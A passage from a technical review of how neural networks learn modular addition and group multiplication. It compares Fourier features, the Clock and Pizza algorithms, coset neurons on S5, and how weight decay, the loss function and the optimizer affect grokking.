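He and colleagues measured the benefit of extra frequencies in networks they built by hand rather than trained. For p = 23, they gave every neuron cosine weights with aligned phases, spread the phases evenly around the circle, and averaged the cross-entropy over all possible choices of frequencies.

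| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

They describe this as a comparison at a fixed budget of 128 neurons, but the losses do not fit that description. With quadratic activation and shared input weights, N neurons at one frequency give answer c the score

N · cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)), where ω = 2πk/p.

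Setting N to 128/11, the average number of neurons per frequency when all 11 frequencies are in use, gives exactly the reported loss of 1.64. With all 128 neurons at one frequency, the loss would be 0.55. The networks with fewer frequencies therefore also seem to have had fewer active neurons, which exaggerates the benefit of each added frequency. Even so, 0.55 is far higher than the loss of the network that uses all 11.

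The formula also shows that the loss in the table measures confidence rather than accuracy. Because p is odd, the factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2) is never zero, so even the single-frequency network gives the right answer on every input.

Trained networks need several frequencies to be accurate. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency in a trained embedding, the network could no longer add. With two frequencies the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

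### Two ways to add angles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that two different computations can use the same embedding frequencies. In both, the embedding places the number a on a circle at angle ωa.

The method they call the Clock multiplies coordinates, as in

cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb = cos(ω(a + b)),

and gives answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)). The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle instead. This midpoint is

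cos(ω(a − b)/2) · (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

Its direction from the centre gives half the angle of a + b, except that the first factor may be negative and turn it around. Absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, remove this ambiguity. The result is approximately the score with the unwanted factor from Yip and colleagues' analysis:

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Other frequencies can help because they arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network that used the Pizza method, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and adding three more at double the frequencies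 brought it to 100%. Yip and colleagues later traced these doubled frequencies to the x/2 part of ReLU.

Whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza method depends on attention. Attention computes weights from the inputs and multiplies other vectors by them, so it can supply the products that the Clock needs. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with varying proportions of learned and constant attention. Those with mostly constant attention used the Pizza method, and those with mostly learned attention used the Clock. At intermediate proportions, some networks appeared to combine the two.

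As Zhong and colleagues increased the model's width from 32 to 512, it took a larger proportion of learned attention to produce the Clock algorithm. They suggest this is because linear layers become more capable as they widen, while each attention weight remains a single number.

In the Pizza method, at least with constant attention, the hidden neurons do the multiplication, as the feature theorems assume. In a Clock network, attention computes products of the inputs before the hidden layer. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, two of the four attention heads each computed such products at a single frequency. The proofs therefore do not explain the frequencies in a Clock network's weights, even though those frequencies match the theorems' predictions.

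### What happens in deeper networks

About 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their test for clean circles in the embeddings, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed different shapes, including lines and three-dimensional curves.

These percentages come from a strict test by Zhong and colleagues, who took the four directions in which the embedding varies most and required the dominant frequency's share to average at least 0.995. A network can fail even if its embedding consists of perfect circles, because when two circles have equal size, their directions of largest variation are not unique and the analysis can return mixtures of both frequencies. Ding and colleagues also found that such directions only loosely match the individual frequencies. The test therefore probably understates how common circles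 are, though the lines and winding curves show that some networks do learn something else.

McCracken and colleagues examined the neurons in networks with one to four layers. At every network depth, a cosine of a and a cosine of b with the same frequency described the first-layer neurons' inputs well. For later layers without attention, they fitted a sum of such waves, using all the frequencies found in the first layer. Replacing the neurons with these fits usually preserved the networks' accuracy. Later layers can thus work with waves, but a fit with several frequencies does not show that each neuron has only one. In transformers, the fits for later layers also needed waves in a + b, because the network had already begun to combine the inputs.

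Width affects purity in one-layer networks too. Many neurons in narrow networks had a second, weaker frequency, which became less common as McCracken and colleagues increased the width. At widths of around 2,048, a few neurons instead learned waves with a half-integer number of turns, such as 5.5, over the n numbers. The Fourier transform spreads such a wave over neighbouring frequencies, so its dominant-frequency share is typically only about 0.4, even though the wave looks regular. None of the theorems about purity predicts these neurons.

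With the composite modulus 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66. For example, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it takes the same value on all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. Each such set of numbers is a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup. With a prime modulus, no wave repeats before it has covered all the numbers, so a neuron can only respond similarly to numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. As they acknowledge, every cosine neuron fits this description, so the term can be used to describe different networks but adds no prediction about their weights.

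### Which representations appear in S5

Networks trained on non-commutative groups also learn only some of the available representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks with different random seeds on S5, which has six non-trivial irreducible representations. Most often a network used just two, usually the sign representation and the standard one, which is what remains of the 5×5 permutation matrices after removing the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). No network used the six-dimensional representation. Transformers learned fewer representations than networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

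Their main network had 128 hidden neurons and a learned embedding for each input. Seven neurons belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard one, and two were always off. Morwani and colleagues used 2,000 hidden neurons in the network that matched the margin theorem on S5. The theorem's construction uses 2d³ neurons for a representation of dimension d, which is 128 for the standard representation and 432 for the six-dimensional one. Having too few neurons may therefore explain part of the low coverage, but it cannot explain all of it, because some of these networks learned five-dimensional representations, for which the construction uses 250 neurons.

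The starting weights don't explain the choice on S5 either, although they account for the mix of representations that He and colleagues saw on S4. On S5, the six-dimensional representation has 30% (36/120) of the energy of a random list, the standard representation has 13%, and the sign representation has less than 1%. If these percentages decided the outcome, the six-dimensional representation would be the most common. The two experiments differ in activation, embedding and regularization, so the rule from S4 may hold only for networks like those in the theorem.

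### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai and colleagues interpreted their networks as multiplying representation matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied networks trained in the same way on permutations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found circuits based on cosets and took this as evidence against the matrix interpretation.

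A single neuron can fit both interpretations. Let a and b be permutations of five objects, with ab meaning b first and then a. Choose two positions s and t and five numbers p₁ to p₅, and define the neuron's input lists as follows:

- u(a) = pᵢ, where i is the position that a sends to s
- v(b) = −pⱼ, where j is the position to which b sends t

The lists u and v each take only five values, one per coset of 24 permutations. The product ab sends t to s exactly when i = j. In that case the ReLU neuron outputs max(pᵢ − pⱼ, 0) = 0. If the neuron is active, ab does not send t to s, and a negative output weight can lower the scores of all answers that send t to s. Enough neurons of this kind rule out every wrong answer.

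The same neuron has the form that the theory for quadratic activation predicts. Apart from a constant, u lies entirely in the standard representation. Its coefficient matrix has rank one because it is a column (which selects s) times a row (which holds the numbers pᵢ). The matrix of v also has rank one. The coset account is more specific than this theory, because a rank-one neuron need not be a coset neuron. If an arbitrary vector replaces the column that selects s, u can take a different value on each of the 120 permutations.

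Chughtai and colleagues did not report the rank of the coefficient matrices, but one of their measurements gives an indirect test. For the 119 standard neurons, they measured how much of the variance in the activation comes from the standard representation of a, of b and of ab. The table compares their averages with exact values for two idealized ReLU neurons. One is the coset neuron above with evenly spaced numbers pᵢ. The other has a full-rank coefficient matrix, with u(a) equal to the trace of the standard representation at a and v(b) equal to minus the trace at b.

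| Neurons | From a | From b | From ab | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained standard neurons, average | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Coset neuron, rank one | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Trace neuron, full rank | 59.0% | 16.5% | 0.8% | 23.7% |

The trained neurons closely match the coset neuron. Even spacing is a natural choice because, for a given sum of squared weights, it maximizes the neuron's average activation on the inputs with i ≠ j. Only the share from ab helps the network compute the answer, and the full-rank neuron has very little of it. The comparison suggests that trained ReLU neurons on S5 have rank one, or nearly so, and also respond to cosets. However, it uses averages from only one network and is not a substitute for measuring the singular values.

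The singular values that He and colleagues measured for the 21-element group came from networks with quadratic activation, so they do not settle the question for ReLU.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, brings the matrix and coset accounts closer together. It uses its description of ReLU networks trained on S5 to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy, with less computation than checking every input. For 45% of the networks, the bound is at least 95%. The other networks may still work as described, since their bounds may be weak only because the proof is too loose.

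### Addition in language models

Fourier features also appear in language models, which lie outside the assumptions of every theorem covered here because they have many layers, train on text and add ordinary decimal numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues found that the models use low frequencies to help estimate the size of a sum and high frequencies to determine properties such as whether it is even. Models that they trained on addition without pretraining on text used only the low frequencies and were less accurate. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models represent numbers on a helix with periods such as 10 and 100, and proposed that the models add them with a version of the Clock method. These periods fit the decimal system, so the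 training data probably influences which frequencies a language model learns, whereas the one-hot inputs in the theorems treat all frequencies alike.

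## Experiments that change the loss and the regularizer

Networks trained on the full table can develop Fourier features without a regularizer. He and colleagues derive single-frequency neurons from cross-entropy training without weight decay. The full table leaves no unseen pairs, so generalization becomes a separate question only when some pairs are left out of training. A network can then fit the training data by memorising it, and weight decay can determine whether it ever generalizes, although some networks generalize without it.

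### Part of the table, no weight decay

Gromov trained quadratic networks on 49% of the addition table with squared loss, plain gradient descent and no regularizer. The networks first learned all the training answers while failing on unseen pairs, and much later they suddenly generalized. Their weights became periodic only after memorization, while the training loss was still falling slowly. The squared loss was still above zero when training accuracy reached 100%, so the remaining error could still change the features. If the training loss leveled off too early, the network kept its memorized solution.

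Gromov's networks generalized without regularization or adaptive optimizers, though both made generalization happen sooner and with less data. Earlier work had suggested that they were essential. Gromov cites a 2022 blog post by Nanda and Lieberum, which argued that grokking requires regularization, and *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022), according to which networks trained with Adam but no regularization generalize only after the training loss explodes.

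Cross-entropy does not always need weight decay either. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi and colleagues trained quadratic networks by gradient descent on 2p^(5/3) pairs, which is 41% of the table for p = 113 and 26% for p = 433. The networks generalized with practically no regularization. The penalty on the largest weight had a strength of only 10⁻²⁰, so with a learning rate of 10 it could change a weight by at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ over 50,000 steps. After the networks had fitted the training data, their kernels changed greatly. This shows that the features changed, but not that they became Fourier features.

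In two other experiments, by contrast, the networks failed to generalise. Without weight decay, the GELU networks in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* learned all their training labels but got every unseen pair wrong. With weak decay, the ReLU networks of Pracher and colleagues had still only memorised their training data after 24,000 updates.

| Experiment | Activation | Loss | Optimizer | Part of table | Weight decay | Generalized? |
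|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Quadratic | Squared | Gradient descent | 49% | None | Yes |
| *Why Do You Grok?* | Quadratic | Cross-entropy | Gradient descent | 26% to 41% | Practically none | Yes |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | GELU | Cross-entropy | Adam | 80%, with 10% wrong labels | None | No |
| Pracher and colleagues | ReLU | Squared | Gradient descent | 70% | Very weak | Not within 24,000 updates |

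Each loss was used in one experiment where the network generalized and one where it did not, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference. The choice of activation matches the results better, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

One possible reason is that GELU and ReLU have a linear part, while the quadratic activation does not. On the full table, the linear part drops out of the leading gradient. On an incomplete table, the cancellation fails. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* estimates the effect for smooth activations when a fraction ρ of the table is available and a fraction α of its labels is random. On average, the part of the gradient that produces Fourier features is 1 − α times as strong as on a clean full table, whatever ρ is. The random deviation from this average has a variance of order at most

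(1 − ρ + α)/(ρp³) · (c₁²ε² + c₂²ε⁴),

where ε bounds the weights, and c₁ and c₂ are the linear and quadratic coefficients of the activation. The Fourier-producing gradient is proportional to ε², whereas the deviation from the linear part is proportional to ε. For very small weights, the linear part can therefore dominate and push the network towards fitting its particular training pairs. In the paper's own tests, however, the simplified gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the exact ones, so this problem need not be severe in practice.

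The starting scale may also matter. With 500 neurons and p = 97, Gromov's scaling gives starting scores of about 0.0008, compared with a target of 1 for the correct answer. The starting scores in Pracher and colleagues' networks are about 0.3. Mohamadi and colleagues found that smaller starting weights could remove the delay between memorizing and generalizing under both losses, but training then took longer overall.

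### How cross-entropy training can stall

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering cross-entropy by scaling up its weights, but the gradients shrink exponentially as the gap between the correct scores and the others grows. Rounding errors eventually become a problem too. Pracher and colleagues cite *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) for these numerical effects.

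A short calculation shows when rounding matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Suppose that p = 113 and the correct answer leads each of the 112 wrong ones by L. Its probability is then

1/(1 + 112·e^(−L)).

When L exceeds about 21.4, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1. The gradient for that answer's score is this probability minus 1, so it is zero, and only tiny gradients for the wrong answers remain.

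Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the scores small. 64-bit numbers raise the limit on L to about 41.5, but the gradients still become tiny. Plain gradient descent slows down long before it reaches either limit. Adam can reach them sooner because it enlarges small gradients.

Rounding could have contributed to the failure of the GELU networks without weight decay, but we cannot tell from their accuracy curves whether it did. Rounding does not explain why Pracher and colleagues' networks only memorised, because they were trained with squared loss, which does not have the same rounding limit.

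### From memorising to ignoring wrong labels

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* also compares four strengths of weight decay. The networks had 2,000 GELU neurons and trained with cross-entropy on 80% of the table for p = 113. A tenth of the training pairs, or about 1,020, had random labels.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
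| 0 | Learned | Learned | 0% correct |
| 10⁻⁴ | Learned | Learned | Almost 100% correct |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Learned | Ignored | Almost all correct |
| 10⁻³ | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

The second row shows that a network can learn the rule for addition and still remember about a thousand exceptions, so generalization does not require a network to forget what it has memorised. Increasing the weight decay removes the exceptions first and then the rule.

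The survival threshold from the theory of small scores suggests why this happens in that order. Compare a neuron made of three cosines with one made of three spikes, which memorises a single pair. A cosine neuron contributes to every pair in the table, whereas a spike neuron gets its useful gradient from one pair out of p². If both start with amplitude m in all three lists, the quadratic part of the activation makes them grow when

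- m > 2pλ/c₂ for the cosine neuron
- m > p²λ/c₂ for the spike neuron.

A cosine neuron has longer weight vectors than a spike neuron of the same amplitude, because most of their entries are nonzero. After correcting for this, the spike neuron still has to be √(p/2) times as long as the cosine neuron to survive, or 7.5 times for p = 113. This calculation assumes plain gradient flow on the full table, ignores the linear part of GELU, and doesn't account for real networks being able to spread a memorised answer across many neurons. It therefore explains the order but not the exact decay strengths.

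A falling loss does not show that a network is learning the rule. Early in training, the loss on randomly labelled pairs fell faster than the loss on correctly labelled ones. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* explains this by counting examples that share both an input and an answer, since training on one also helps with the other. Random labels sometimes give two examples with the same first number the same answer, which correct labels never do. On a table with 10% random labels, a randomly labelled pair shares one input and its answer with about two other pairs on average, compared with 0.2 for a correctly labelled pair.

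In these experiments, AdamW needed weight decay about 1,000 times stronger than Adam did to produce similar results. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient and then divides the total by the typical size of recent gradients. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, without this division. A factor of 1,000 would correspond to typical gradients of about 0.001. So the decay of 2.0 that He and colleagues used with AdamW is not comparable to a decay of 2.0 under Adam.

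Quadratic and ReLU networks generalized well to unseen pairs with suitable decay, but tanh networks did poorly at every decay strength tested. These networks had no biases, which supports the explanation that biases allowed Swaroop's tanh networks to learn addition.

### Four outcomes across 7,560 runs

Pracher and colleagues varied weight decay together with the learning rate. They trained a network with 256 ReLU neurons and no biases on 368 of the 529 pairs for p = 23, using squared loss and full-batch gradient descent. The grid combined 84 learning rates between 0.1 and 100 with 90 decay strengths between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻³. Every run lasted 24,000 updates and started from the same weights.

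They sorted the runs by whether accuracy exceeded 90%:

- Memorising: only training accuracy was above 90% at the end.
- Grokking: training and held-out accuracy were both above 90% at the end.
- Forgetting: training accuracy exceeded 90% at some point but ended below it.
- Not fitting: the remaining runs, in which training accuracy never exceeded 90%.

In one example of forgetting, training accuracy peaked at 94.8% and ended at 20.4%. The networks never fit the data when the learning rate was too high, above roughly 19 for weak decay.

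The border between memorising and grokking depends mainly on the product of the learning rate η and the decay strength λ. Each update shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ before applying the data gradient, so after s updates a weight that receives no data gradient shrinks to about exp(−ηλs) times its initial size. The theory predicts that the delay before generalization is proportional to 1/(ηλ), and the grid results broadly match this.

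At the fitted border, ηλs reaches about 2.6 by the end of the run, by which time a weight subject only to decay would have shrunk to 7% of its original size. One grokking run reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 8,300, when ηλs was 2.3. One memorizing run had reached only 0.7 when training stopped. It might have generalized with more updates, so the memorizing region of the grid is not necessarily permanent.

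Gromov's networks generalized without weight decay, which would be impossible if the delay always grew like 1/(ηλ). Feature learning must therefore have another source besides weight decay, at least for quadratic activation. Pracher and colleagues tested decay strengths only down to 5 × 10⁻⁶, so their results do not cover training without it.

### What the fitted curves establish

The border was somewhat steeper than the theory predicts. On logarithmic axes, the learning rate needed for grokking fell with a slope of −1.17 as decay increased. An exact inverse relationship would give a slope of −1, and the full theoretical curve, which accounts for the kernel's growth slowing as it nears its final strength, had a slope of −0.90 over the same range.

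To fit that curve, Pracher and colleagues adjusted four parameters: the kernel strength at the start of slow feature learning, the kernel strength needed for generalization, the strength of the feedback and an overall time factor. In the best fit, the kernel strength needed for generalization was only 0.03% higher than the starting strength. The time factor made the process about 25 times slower than the original equations predict.

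These values do not match an explanation in which features grow substantially before the network generalizes. Pracher and colleagues caution that the fitted strengths do not measure the kernel. The fit supports the predicted relationship between learning rate and decay, but it is not evidence of how much the features grew.

The same fit gives 7 × 10⁻⁴ as the highest decay at which the network generalizes. A separate fit gives 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ as the highest decay at which it still retains its training answers. So only a narrow range of decay strengths prevents this network from generalizing while letting it retain those answers.

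A second grid used a transformer with one block and four attention heads, again with p = 23 and squared loss, this time between the answer probabilities and the targets. It combined 42 learning rates with 45 decay strengths, for 1,890 runs of 60,000 updates each. The transformer also memorized at weak decay, generalized at intermediate decay and failed at stronger decay or high learning rates. Its delay again grew roughly like 1/(ηλ), even though biases, attention and normalization all break the homogeneity that the theory requires. In the runs that generalized, held-out accuracy typically first reached 80% when ηλs was 0.92.

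Both grids used one set of starting weights and one selection of training pairs, so they do not show how much the borders vary between random seeds. They also measure accuracy rather than frequencies, so they show that a network in the grokking region has learned to answer unseen questions, but not whether its neurons are pure.

### How features change under weight decay

Pracher and colleagues studied the features of a single ReLU network trained on half the pairs for p = 97. They averaged its kernel over pairs with the same answer, which gave a 97×97 matrix, and normalized the matrix to remove the effect of overall growth. The matrix's periodic pattern became stronger between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already high for much of that time. Its leading eigenvectors came to resemble waves. The network as a whole therefore became more Fourier-like after memorizing,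 but this matrix cannot show how many frequencies each neuron contains.

He and colleagues followed the neurons themselves in a run on 75% of the table for p = 23, with cross-entropy, AdamW and a weight decay of 2.0. They divide it into three stages:

- Up to about step 2,200, the network memorised its training pairs. Many neurons already had a visible main frequency and roughly aligned phases, with noise at other frequencies.
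- Until about step 10,000, the main frequencies grew while the others shrank. The total size of the weights increased, and the test loss dropped sharply.
- After that, the weights shrank, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

They attribute the removal of the other frequencies to weight decay, and the timing makes this plausible. At the learning rate of 10⁻⁴ from their main experiments, decay would shrink each weight by 0.02% per step. Between steps 2,200 and 10,000, the amplitude of a frequency with no support from the data would fall to 21% of its starting value, and its energy to about 4%. However, competition between frequencies can also make one of them dominant without decay, and this run does not separate the two effects.

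In this run, only about 37 of the 529 pairs tested whether the network had learned addition. Both inputs share one list of weights, so the network gives the same output for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. If one is in the training set, the network can answer the other without having learned addition. With a random 75% split, this applies to about 72% of the test pairs, which explains why test accuracy was already around 70% at the end of memorisation. At that point, the network got all the remaining test pairs wrong.

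The symmetry also affected the order of memorisation. The network first learned training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set, since these count twice in the loss. Its accuracy on the other training pairs meanwhile fell to zero, and it learned them only afterwards.

In the GELU networks of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, the few neurons that grew despite decay had a high dominant-frequency share. Almost all of the gradient behind their growth came from correctly labelled pairs. Decay can therefore make a network's features purer by removing neurons with mixed frequencies, without making every neuron pure.

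Features can also keep changing after accuracy stops improving. Gromov measured how concentrated the neurons' Fourier energy was during a run with AdamW. The concentration rose slowly from the beginning of training, rose faster around the time of generalization, and kept rising after held-out accuracy reached 100%. More training and more data increased the concentration, and AdamW aligned the neurons' phases more closely than plain gradient descent did.

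### Comparing the two losses

None of these experiments includes two runs that differ only in their loss. *Why Do You Grok?* comes closest, using the same quadratic architecture with squared loss and with cross-entropy. In both cases the kernel changed little until the network had fitted its training data, then changed substantially as the network generalized. But the squared-loss version trained on triples (a, b, c) rather than pairs, and the strength of its penalty on the largest weight was 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻²⁰. Gromov writes that periodic features appear whatever the loss, but the runs in Gromov's paper use squared loss.

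A fair comparison of squared loss and cross-entropy would have to account for their different scales. Common software averages squared loss over all p scores as well as over the examples. When the scores are small, this makes the gradient from the data weaker than under cross-entropy by a factor of p/2, apart from the effect on the mean score. The same weight decay is then p/2 times stronger relative to the data, which is 56.5 times for p = 113. Two runs with identical settings could therefore have different outcomes even if both losses favoured the same features.

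Measuring training by ηλs allows an indirect comparison of the two losses. In the cross-entropy run of He and colleagues, the sharp improvement on unseen pairs ended around step 10,000, when ηλs was about 2. The squared-loss ReLU networks of Pracher and colleagues had similar values, 2.3 in the example for p = 23 and 2.1 for the average time to 50% accuracy in their paired runs for p = 97 without the extra kernel penalty. The optimizers and accuracy thresholds differ, so the agreement may be partly coincidental, but these values don't suggest that either loss needs much more decay than the other.

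### Fourier structure without neurons

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found related structure without training a neural network by gradient descent. In *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, they used recursive feature machines, which alternate between fitting a kernel method and adjusting its kernel. Each adjustment gives more weight to the input directions that most affect the predictions. The method finds these directions using the average gradient outer product, a matrix computed by multiplying the predictor's gradient at each training input by its own transpose and averaging the results.

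According to Pracher and colleagues, this method also generalizes only after a delay on modular arithmetic. Its features form a matrix of circulant blocks and emerge after the training loss has vanished. Each row of a circulant block is the row above shifted by one place, so an entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers. Applying such a block to a wave can change its amplitude and phase but not its frequency. The matrix can therefore connect the two inputs at the same frequency but cannot mix different frequencies.

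This result is consistent with the proof in *Why Do You Grok?* that kernel methods fail with too few examples, because that proof covers only kernels that do not depend on the training data.

Fourier structure in modular arithmetic therefore does not require a particular neuron activation, cross-entropy or weight decay on a network's layers. The symmetry of the addition table and features that adapt to the answers may be enough. But a recursive feature machine has no hidden neurons that could have single frequencies or aligned phases, and its circulant matrix can contain every frequency at once. This experiment therefore supports a Fourier description of the whole predictor, but no prediction about individual neurons.
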